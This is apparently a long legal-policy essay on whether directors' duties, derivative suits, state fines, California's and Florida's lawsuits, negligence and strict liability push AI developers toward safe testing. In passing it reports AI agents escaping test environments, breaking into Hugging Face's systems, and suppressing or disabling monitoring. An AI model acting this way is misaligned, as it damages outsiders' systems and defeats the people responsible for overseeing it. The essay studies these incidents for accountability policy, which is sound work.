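The oversight duty gives directors a strong reason to have some reporting system and a much weaker reason to have a good one. Creating a functioning safety committee where none existed greatly reduces the chance of liability, but improving its work after that reduces the chance very little, because courts do not punish mediocre oversight. Lawyers' advice follows this pattern. Ervine notes that good board records may persuade a plaintiff's lawyer who requests them not to sue. Such records can reflect real attention to safety, but a company can also produce them mainly to satisfy a future judge.

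Economists have tested whether the threat of suits affects conduct by studying laws that made suits harder to bring in some states but not others. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted universal demand rules, which require every shareholder to make a demand on the board before suing. This removes the option of arguing that a demand would be futile, an option Delaware kept. Researchers compare companies incorporated in states that changed their rules with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after each change. If derivative suits discipline managers, managers' conduct should get worse where the suits become harder to bring.

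The results are mixed. Ian Appel found in *Governance by Litigation* that companies adopted more provisions protecting managers from shareholders after rule changes made suits harder, which suggests that the threat of suits had restrained them. But Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018) that companies also published more earnings forecasts and other voluntary information after the changes. Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso found in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* that affected companies innovated more. That would be a drawback of derivative suits if the threat of them discourages useful risks, though the public might not want an AI developer to take some of the risks that suits discourage.

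These three studies measured governance, disclosure and innovation. None measured accidents, pollution or breaches of safety law, so they cannot show whether the threat of a suit would make an AI developer contain its agents better. The rules also changed well before Marchand, at a time when oversight claims over safety rarely succeeded.

A more basic dispute is whether the method works. Dain Donelson and colleagues re-examined the laws in *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (2022) and found little sign that they had reduced the risk of derivative suits. This is plausible, partly because a board's power to refuse a demand matters only in suits that would otherwise have survived, and most derivative suits were already weak. If the laws barely changed the threat of suits, differences in conduct after their adoption must have some other cause, and the studies provide little evidence either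 way about the effect of derivative suits.

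## What directors' duties achieve when directors do not pay

Directors seldom pay any of their own money, even when a derivative suit succeeds. Meta's shareholders sought $8 billion from Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers over breaches of Facebook users' privacy. The defendants settled in 2025 for $190 million, and their liability insurance covered the payment, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. If insurers pay, the threat of damages is unlikely to be directors' main reason to take the oversight duty seriously. Defenders of the duty argue that it works through reputation, legal advice and the reforms that companies promise when they settle.

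### Why directors rarely pay

In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. The ruling alarmed directors and their insurers. The next year, Delaware allowed companies to adopt exculpation clauses, charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, even grossly negligent ones. An oversight claim can survive these clauses because it alleges bad faith, which the clauses do not cover.

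Since 2022, Delaware companies have also been able to protect senior officers, but only against claims that shareholders bring on their own behalf, such as a class action over a merger. The protection does not cover derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. An AI developer's head of security could therefore still have to pay for a grossly careless decision to restart a dangerous test, if the board or a court let the suit go ahead.

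Companies also indemnify their directors, promising to cover the costs of being sued. They usually advance the legal fees as a case proceeds. If an injured outsider sues a director who acted in good faith, the company can pay the damages too. In a derivative suit, the damages go to the company, so reimbursing the director would cancel the payment. Delaware law lets the company cover the legal costs of such a suit but not the damages.

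Delaware lets a company buy directors' and officers' insurance for losses that it could not lawfully reimburse, and the company normally pays the premiums. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and similar misconduct, but the exclusion often applies only after a court has established the misconduct in a final judgment.

That condition gives both sides a strong reason to settle. Suppose a company's directors have $300 million of insurance and $50 million of their own money, and shareholders win a $2 billion judgment. The shareholders can collect up to $350 million if the insurer pays, but only $50 million if they prove misconduct so serious that the judge's findings release the insurer. Their lawyers, who usually receive a share of the recovery, therefore prefer a settlement that the insurer will pay, as do directors who want to protect their own money. In most settlements the defendants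 admit nothing, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

This arithmetic did not hold in Meta's case, because Zuckerberg is one of the richest people in the world and could have paid a very large judgment. The insurers still paid the whole settlement.

### What directors should do and what courts penalise

Corporate lawyers distinguish the standard of conduct, which is how directors should behave, from the standard of review, which is the test a court uses to decide whether they are liable. The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg set out the distinction in a 1993 article. In much of the law the two standards are the same. For example, a motorist should drive with reasonable care, and she has to pay for the damage if she doesn't.

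The standard of conduct for directors is much stricter than the standard for holding them liable. They ought to respond well to a warning, but the McDonald's ruling shows that even a grossly negligent response does not make them liable for failed oversight.

The gap between directors' legal duties and what they personally pay is partly deliberate. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) notes that if directors faced too much personal risk, qualified people might refuse to serve, and those who did might become excessively cautious. The public might welcome some extra caution at an AI developer, but it would gain less if the people best able to question the engineers refused to join the board.

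### How many directors have paid

Black and his co-authors searched for cases in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning board members who are not company executives, had personally paid damages or legal costs. They found 13 cases in 25 years. Only one, Van Gorkom, involved payments after a trial. In the others, directors contributed to a settlement or paid for their own defence. Ten of the cases concerned failed oversight, but the researchers thought the facts of most of those ten were unlikely to recur at a company with good modern insurance.

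The best-known payments by outside directors followed the collapses of WorldCom and Enron. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million, plus $1.5 million to settle a government suit over employees' retirement savings. Investors in both companies had sued under federal securities law, which penalises false statements to investors, and the lead plaintiff in each case had insisted that the directors contribute personally. New York's comptroller, who ran the WorldCom suit, said he wanted to send a message to every public company's directors.

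Black and colleagues call the conditions for such payments a "perfect storm": the company must be insolvent, with likely damages larger than it and its insurers can pay; investors must have a strong securities claim; and the people most at fault must have enough money to be worth pursuing. At a solvent company, a plaintiff who insists that directors pay with their own money usually has to accept less for investors overall.

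An AI developer could meet these conditions if a disaster bankrupted it and investors showed that its share prospectus had misdescribed its safety practices. Stock listings make this more plausible. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share in November 2026, according to a Financial Times headline carried by the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Even then, the directors would be paying for the company's statements to investors rather than for running an unsafe test.

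The count ended before the recent growth in oversight claims, and it left out executives. A later case shows that directors do sometimes give up money. In 2023, Tesla's directors settled a suit over their own pay for a stated $735 million, much of it in stock and options that they returned to the company, according to The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025). But they were returning pay they had received, whereas a director accused of failed oversight has usually gained nothing comparable to return. The cross-country comparison *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* found that outside directors rarely paid in other countries either, despite large differences in the law.

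### How a duty could work without payment

Black and colleagues concluded that outside directors who perform poorly have more to fear from lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations than from financial loss. Other scholars have argued for directors' duties on similar grounds.

Edward Rock's *Saints and Sinners* (1997) is the classic account of how directors' duties can influence conduct even when directors do not pay. Rock studied Delaware's decisions on management buyouts, deals in which executives buy the company they run. The judges seldom made anyone pay, but they wrote long, detailed accounts of what particular directors, bankers and lawyers had done, and praised or criticised them for it. Rock compared these opinions to sermons. Lawyers explained the lessons to their clients, and over time directors learned a fairly detailed standard of good conduct that was much more demanding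 than the test for liability.

Marchand, the Blue Bell ice cream case, fits this account. The defendants settled without a finding against them, but any director who read the opinion learned that board minutes should show some discussion of safety. Lawyers spread such lessons quickly. A week after Alphabet's shareholders filed their settlement in 2025, attorneys were telling other companies to make sure their boards actively monitored risk, as Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet's $500 Million Settlement Shows Need for Risk Oversight* (2025) reports. The month after the Meta settlement, a magazine for company directors published *Five Takeaways for Directors from the Meta Class-Action Lawsuit*.

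Roy Shapira's theory is that lawsuits can affect directors through their reputations. When a company gets into trouble, outsiders often cannot tell whether its directors ignored a problem or were merely unlucky. A lawsuit can produce the emails and testimony that settle the question, and investors or other boards can then treat the directors accordingly. There is some evidence that they do, since Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani found in 2007 that outside directors of companies sued for financial fraud tended to lose seats on other companies' boards. It is less clear whether a safety failure would have the same effect, because the investors who elect directors lose money from fraud but may profit from a risky model release.

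The defendants in the Meta suit went through much of what Black and colleagues describe. The plaintiffs questioned 26 witnesses under oath before trial, including Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and Peter Thiel, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025). They obtained more than 1.7 million documents. PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures* reports that the court also partly granted a request to sanction Sandberg and another director, Jeffrey Zients, whom the plaintiffs accused of failing to preserve evidence.

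Yet the public heard little of this. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls the case perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to reach trial. It settled on the second morning, before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement protected the directors' money and spared them a judge's written opinion on their conduct. That is a problem for both theories, because Rock's depends on such opinions and Shapira's depends on the evidence becoming public.

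### What Meta's directors agreed to

The suit arose from a 2012 order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, requiring Facebook to improve its privacy practices. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, and in 2019 the company paid the FTC $5 billion. Shareholders claimed that the directors had failed to make Facebook obey the order. They also claimed that the board had agreed to the $5 billion to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The defendants denied the claims.

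The $190 million was about 2.4 percent of what the shareholders had sought. Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy* reports that the court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $53.6 million in fees and $4.4 million in expenses. That would leave Meta with about $132 million.

Meta set out the accompanying reforms in *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025). Each quarter, a board committee will receive a summary of privacy concerns that staff raise through the whistleblower hotline. The hotline and the ban on retaliation already existed, but Meta will mention privacy violations more explicitly in its whistleblower policy. Directors will get their own code of conduct. The lead independent director will take over from Zuckerberg in deciding whether a director has a conflict of interest, and a board committee will decide disputed cases. The chief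 legal officer must approve executives' plans for selling shares.

Zuckerberg's loss of power over conflicts is a real change, because a director who depends on the chief executive's goodwill is less likely to challenge him. Meta also acknowledged that the litigation was a significant factor in its appointment of several new independent directors since 2018. But the reforms don't specify how engineers should handle user data. The FTC's 2019 order, which lasts twenty years, affects that much more directly.

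### What Alphabet agreed to

Alphabet's shareholders alleged that its directors had let Google break competition law in search, advertising and its app store. In the *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), Alphabet promised to spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years. The D&O Diary ranks this among the largest derivative settlements ever, but notes that the money appears to come from the company. The directors paid nothing, so a suit brought for Alphabet's benefit left the company with an expense.

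Judge Rita Lin asked how much of the $500 million Alphabet had promised to spend on compliance was new. Alphabet replied in its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the figure was a guaranteed minimum and that it did not centrally track all its existing compliance costs. Lin found it hard to believe that a company would promise that much without a reasonable estimate of what it already spent.

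At a hearing in July 2025, Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, gave Judge Lin figures of $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 for a single project to centralise compliance. The minimum promised in the settlement averages $50 million a year. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), Lin compared that promise to offering her teenage son an allowance of at least $15 when he had been getting $20 for years. Feldman expected the company to spend the money much faster than the deadline required, as it had nearly done with a $310 million commitment from an earlier settlement. Lin still concluded that the deal did not necessarily involve a large new spending commitment.

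She saw more value in a new board committee for risk and compliance. The audit committee had previously handled these matters, and the plaintiffs' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, said it was mainly concerned with the accounts. He had read the board's minutes and said they recorded warnings from regulators but gave no indication that anything changed as a result. Many other problems, he said, never reached the board. The two sides had argued over the new committee for more than a year. Feldman said he did not believe Alphabet would have agreed to it without the suit.

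The cause of the other reforms is much less clear. Alphabet began many of them around 2022, after the shareholders had sued and while several governments were investigating the company. Lin thought the investigations were the more likely cause. Feldman answered that if judges gave no credit for reforms made during a lawsuit, plaintiffs' lawyers would tell companies to delay reforms until they had settled. That is a fair point about incentives, but it doesn't show that the suit caused the reforms. Lin gave the settlement final approval in September 2025 and awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they had requested, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

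### Reasons for doubt

Someone also has to check whether a company carries out its promises. Alphabet's settlement terms require one progress update to the new committee, within 18 months of final approval, and let the committee decide whether it needs more. Most of the provisions have to last only four years, and several apply only "as necessary and appropriate". The court kept the power to enforce the settlement, as Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports, but a judge can do little about a failure unless someone discovers it and tells the court. An outside monitor who reported to the court would make it more likely that the judge finds out.

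Insurers could in principle do some of this checking. Just as a fire insurer may charge less for a building with sprinklers, an insurer of directors could charge less for a board with good safety oversight. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in this market for a series of articles and a book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). They found that insurers consider a company's governance when they set the price, but rarely monitor the company afterwards or make it change its practices. The differences in price were also too small to deter much misconduct. If weak safety oversight added $5 million a year to an AI developer's premium, that would do little to deter a company that could earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early. The directors also don't pay the premium themselves.

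Boards may also learn the wrong lesson from the courts, because the lawyers' memos that explain what a good board does will also explain how little a court requires. *Duty of Oversight* reports that after Boeing's directors won dismissal of a second safety suit in August 2026, the law firm Wachtell described a good-faith oversight effort, "appropriately documented", as a continuing defence. An outsider who sees only the minutes will struggle to tell whether a board that follows this advice supervises safety any better.

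### What happened when Nevada reduced liability

In 2001, Nevada removed most of the threat of liability for directors and officers, which provides one way to test whether that threat matters. The state made exculpation automatic, so shareholders could win damages only if a breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Unlike Delaware's clauses, the Nevada rule also protected directors and officers against some claims of disloyalty.

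Michal Barzuza and David Smith's *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014) found that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30 to 40 percent more likely than companies incorporated elsewhere, including in Delaware, to issue accounts that later needed correcting. Barzuza and Smith thought an important part of the explanation was that managers who expect trouble may choose Nevada because its law protects them, but they also found some evidence that the law itself encouraged misreporting.

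Companies that were already in Nevada in 2001 offer a better test, because they had not moved there for the new law. Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust compared these companies with others before and after the change, and found in 2014 that the Nevada companies had lost value. Investors apparently expected or saw worse management. In 2018, Ofer Eldar reached a more favourable conclusion about small, growing companies with few institutional investors. For these companies, the cost of lawsuits may outweigh the benefit of the discipline that lawsuits provide.

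These studies somewhat support the view that liability restrains managers even though managers rarely pay. But the studies measured accounting errors and share values, which are closer to shareholders' interests than safety is. A manager who feels free to take more risk might raise the company's value by cutting corners on testing. To learn how liability affects safety, researchers would have to run the same comparison on workplace injuries, recalls or pollution.

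Delaware's 2022 protection for officers does not apply to derivative suits, so it barely changes what an officer risks by neglecting safety. A change in officers' behaviour after it took effect would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of the oversight duty.

### What AI companies' boards are likely to do

Boards of AI developers will probably respond to the oversight duty much as Alphabet and Meta did, with more committees, regular reports and careful minutes. Alphabet already has much of this in place. Its new committee oversees regulatory compliance in general, so it could also receive reports on the company's duties under SB 53. Feldman told Lin that most of the $500 million might go to AI regulation in Europe.

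Such changes could help. If safety staff know that a committee wants to hear about escapes from test environments, they can take it a warning that their managers have dismissed. Executives who expect questions from directors have a reason to find out the answers beforehand. Coughlin's complaint that many problems never reached Alphabet's board suggests that a better reporting route is worth having.

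The effect on engineering decisions is much less certain, partly because boards work slowly. Meta's committee will receive its hotline summaries once a quarter, and Alphabet's council of senior executives only has to meet quarterly. The main period that outside investigators examined in the Hugging Face incident lasted less than three weeks, so a quarterly committee could have met just before it began and not again until well after it ended.

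The directors could have influenced what happened in those weeks only through rules set in advance, such as a ban on starting any cyberattack test without automated monitoring, or authority for a named engineer to halt a run without asking permission. A committee might well adopt such rules if its members understand how the tests work. A court would be unlikely to penalise directors for failing to think of them.

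## Fines, damages and court orders against the company

A state seeking a fine from an AI developer, or a business suing one for damages, does not have to show that any director acted in bad faith. The company pays regardless of who made the decision. The weakness of these sanctions is that the sums are limited. American AI safety laws cap fines at low amounts, and a developer that caused a very large disaster would run out of money long before it had paid for the damage.

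### The maximum fines and OpenAI's revenue

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at close to $70 billion a year. If that figure is right, OpenAI was taking in about $133,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 7.5 or 22.5 minutes |
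| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

New York's legislature first passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down. Illinois cannot fine a developer for breaching the main duties in SB 315 until those duties take effect in 2028.

Three percent of $70 billion is $2.1 billion, but an actual EU fine would probably be smaller, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, which may be far below a fast-growing company's current rate. Fines must also be proportionate, and the European Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model, and it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

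No authority is known to have imposed a fine under any of these laws by mid-November 2026. A single $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would not deter the developer in the earlier example, which saves $50 million by skipping a containment fix. If the chance of a sanction were 10 percent, California would have to prove more than 500 violations to deter the developer, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them.

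### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, without relying on those fines. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead cites two much older and broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. No court has tested the state's allegations.

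In its unfair competition claim, the state says that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it deliberately removed their safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. In its nuisance claim, according to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

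The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI objects to being singled out and says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's subpoenas, but OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

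The fine could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the roughly 80 escapes once against each of the two named defendants, the maximum would total $400,000, or three minutes of revenue. But California courts can also count each misleading communication. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set a penalty of $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If the state proved that a million Californians had received a misleading safety claim from OpenAI, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

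The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but required proof that they knew of the danger at the time. This helps explain why California alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because nuisance law did not extend to the sale of lawful products. California can answer that its suit concerns tests OpenAI ran itself. Agents that escape a test and damage a stranger's computers are more like smoke drifting from a factory, a classic nuisance, than like a product that a customer misuses.

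OpenAI could also argue that a court has nothing left to stop because the company has since changed its tests. The state has some evidence against this. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

A court order could require particular precautions, such as automated monitoring before any test of a model's hacking skill. The judge would have to make the order specific enough to enforce, but a detailed order might soon be out of date. California law sets a maximum penalty of $6,000 for each violation of an unfair competition injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. OpenAI would earn $6,000 in about three seconds, so the court's power to hold the company in contempt would matter more than the penalty.

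### Why California used general law

The conduct California describes might also violate SB 53, which bans some misleading statements and requires a developer to follow its published framework. Under the older laws, however, the state does not have to prove that the incident was reportable, which Arnold and Llerena thought doubtful, or find a promise about test environments in OpenAI's framework. It can also ask for a court order and the company's profits as well as a fine. The Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" practice, so the state may be able to use a breach of SB 53 as part of its claim under that law.

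The disadvantage is that developers cannot easily predict what a judge will consider unfair or a nuisance, which weakens their incentive to be careful. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, since general laws leave prosecutors a lot of choice about whom to sue. However, the Attorney General has described conduct that other developers could avoid: removing a model's safeguards for a test, failing to watch the test, and telling the public that the test is closely supervised.

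OpenAI has argued in at least one earlier case that courts should not decide such questions. The plaintiff, who is from Hawaii, writes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the company asked the court to dismiss his suit on the grounds that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument is weaker against a state enforcing laws its own legislature passed.

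### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida, which has no frontier AI safety law, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims. Four rely on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the rest include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable even though the chatbot had encouraged suicide, advised people planning violence and collected children's data without their parents' consent.

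Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade practices law. A violation counts as wilful even if the company did not know, but should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state is also seeking compensation, punitive damages (an extra sum meant to punish) and permanent changes to the product.

On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to apply while the case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). It would also bar OpenAI from describing ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, giving it human attributes, or letting it offer more information after it has answered a question, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the state. To support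 the request, Florida cites the Hugging Face attack and an incident involving an Australian government health system, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the Florida State University shooting that prompted part of the case. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that the company also says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Press coverage through late October mentions no ruling on the injunction.

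An order to halt development would affect OpenAI far more than any fine under SB 53, because rivals could overtake it while it waited for approval. The order would also take effect before an accident, whereas damages come years afterwards. But granting it would require a single state judge to create something close to a licensing system, which none of the three state safety laws contains. The court would have to decide who may approve the guardrails and what they must achieve, and explain why harm to ChatGPT users in Florida justifies control over training unreleased models in California. The demands about minors and marketing fit the state's evidence much better.

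### Suits by other states and by users

In October 2026, a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country, CNA reports. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to the Associated Press, they also claim that it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and pretended to be compassionate. As in Florida, the states say that OpenAI hurt children and deceived adults. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. No ruling on the merits had become public by mid-November.

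Users and their families have also sued. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT caused his suicide. Their claims include negligence, defective design and wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. More than 30 suits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

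These cases will show whether courts treat a chatbot as a product and hold its maker responsible for what a user does after talking to it. They will settle less about liability for internal testing, where there is no user and the injured party may have no relationship with the developer.

### The nonprofit that sued over the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action against OpenAI, and Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided that somebody else should sue. LASST filed suit on September 29, seeking an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit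 "completely without merit". No ruling had become public by mid-November.

LASST relies on a California law against computer hacking, which lets the owner of a hacked computer sue. As far as LASST knows, its own computers were not hacked, so it is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and arguing that the hacking was an unlawful business practice. To sue under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack.

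That argument has some support in case law. In 2023, the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer over a policy that threatened the association's mission, because the association's staff had spent time responding to it. Time spent preparing the suit did not count. OpenAI could answer that LASST explains the dangers of AI anyway, so the attack did not make it spend any extra time or money.

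The hacking claim has a more serious problem, because the law covers someone who "knowingly" enters a computer without permission or causes someone else to. By OpenAI's account, nobody there intended the attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST cites a California rule, in force since January 2026, that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But removing that defence doesn't prove what anyone at OpenAI knew, and a developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability. LASST's best evidence may be the warning signs of late May. A court might infer knowledge if OpenAI kept running the tests after its staff knew that agents could reach the internet, though knowing that agents could escape is different from knowing that they were breaking into Hugging Face.

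### What a victim would have to prove

Had Hugging Face sued, its most obvious claim would have been negligence. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. The American judge Learned Hand put the test for reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

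where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the loss. If monitoring a test costs $100,000 and prevents a 5 percent chance of a $10 million loss, the expected saving is $500,000 and a reasonable developer would install it.

The facts of the Hugging Face attack suit a negligence claim unusually well. OpenAI only had to extend its existing monitoring to these tests, so the burden of precaution (*B*) was probably low, and the signs in May suggested that the probability of harm (*P*) was high. OpenAI itself estimated that this monitoring would have raised the alarm in time, which helps show that the omission mattered.

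Most victims would have a much weaker case. They would need the developer's logs to find out what went wrong but, like shareholders, could not demand them at the start of a suit. They would also have to show what a reasonable developer does, which is hard when only a handful of companies build such systems and their methods change every few months. The developer could blame any criminal who had used the model, or argue that the model's behavior was unforeseeable if nobody had seen it before.

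Courts also often refuse negligence damages to a business that has lost money without any injury or damage to its property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak forced people to leave a Los Angeles suburb. If escaped AI agents shut down a cloud provider for three days, thousands of shops that could not take orders might lose more in total than the provider but recover nothing from the developer.

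Negligence law gives an AI developer little extra reason to be careful if those it harms don't bring claims, even strong ones. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach, and companies that buy from, sell to or invest in an AI developer may prefer to settle quietly.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the victim must prove the harm and its cause but not that the defendant was careless. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should also apply it to training and deploying the most advanced AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supports strict liability in a model bill. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, proposed in *Keep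 the Future Human* (2025) applying it to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with exemptions for weaker or narrower ones.

The main economic argument for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A developer that takes every precaution a court expects pays nothing under negligence, even if its model still has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. It therefore has no legal reason to reduce that risk further. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, so it might delay the model, build a less capable one, or look for new precautions. The difference matters more for AI than for most industries, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe and a court can hardly require a technique that doesn't exist.

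Courts may not apply strict liability to AI as they do to explosives. They usually ask whether an activity remains highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, mostly without harm. Testing an AI agent's hacking skill with its safeguards removed fits these criteria much better than answering questions about recipes, so a court could apply strict liability only to the testing.

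In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out that useful autonomous systems may behave in ways their makers could not foresee, while tort law generally limits liability to foreseeable kinds of harm. Strict liability does not remove that limit. In *Open Robotics* (2011), he argued that makers of robots that users can freely adapt should have some immunity for what users do with them, because fear of lawsuits could push makers towards closed products with fewer uses. This argument for immunity applies fairly well to a model that customers build on, but hardly at all to a developer's own tests.

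Another objection to strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. If a model helps a university find a drug, most of the gain goes to patients, but the developer would bear the full cost of any accident. It might then hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Supporters can reply that the same is true of many industries, and that governments can subsidise products they want more of without leaving accident victims uncompensated.

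The European Union will soon have a partial form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must still show that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive.

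### When the damage is more than the developer can pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). It is particularly serious for AI because the harms people fear most are so large. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, and its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A $1 billion containment system would halve that chance, reducing expected damage by $5 billion (0.5 percent of $1 trillion), so it is well worth its cost.

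| Rule | Expected payment without the system | Expected payment with it | What the system saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the developer could pay everything | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Strict liability, if it can pay $50 billion | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Negligence, if it can pay $50 billion | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |

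A developer that cared only about money would not install the $1 billion system under either negligence or strict liability, but negligence gives it a stronger incentive to do so. Under negligence, installing the system frees the developer from liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes bankruptcy less likely. The developer would install the system under negligence if it could pay more than $100 billion in damages, but under strict liability only if it could pay more than $200 billion.

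This weakens the case for strict liability where its supporters most want it. The result depends on a court recognising that omitting the system was careless. If there were only a 40 percent chance of that, the developer would save $200 million under a negligence rule, and strict liability would be slightly better.

A high share price does not guarantee that a developer could pay damages after a disaster, because a company worth $1 trillion the day before might be worth very little the day after.

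### Whether insurance would help

A government could require developers to carry insurance. If an insurer had to cover the full $1 trillion and knew the risks, it would charge at least $10 billion without the containment system and $5 billion with it. The developer would then be willing to spend $1 billion on the system to get the lower premium.

In the example, a $100 billion policy would not be enough because, together with the developer's own $50 billion, it would make the system worth only $750 million, which is less than it costs. The developer would need more than $150 billion of cover, which would be hard to get because American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1 trillion in capital. Insurers are also cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

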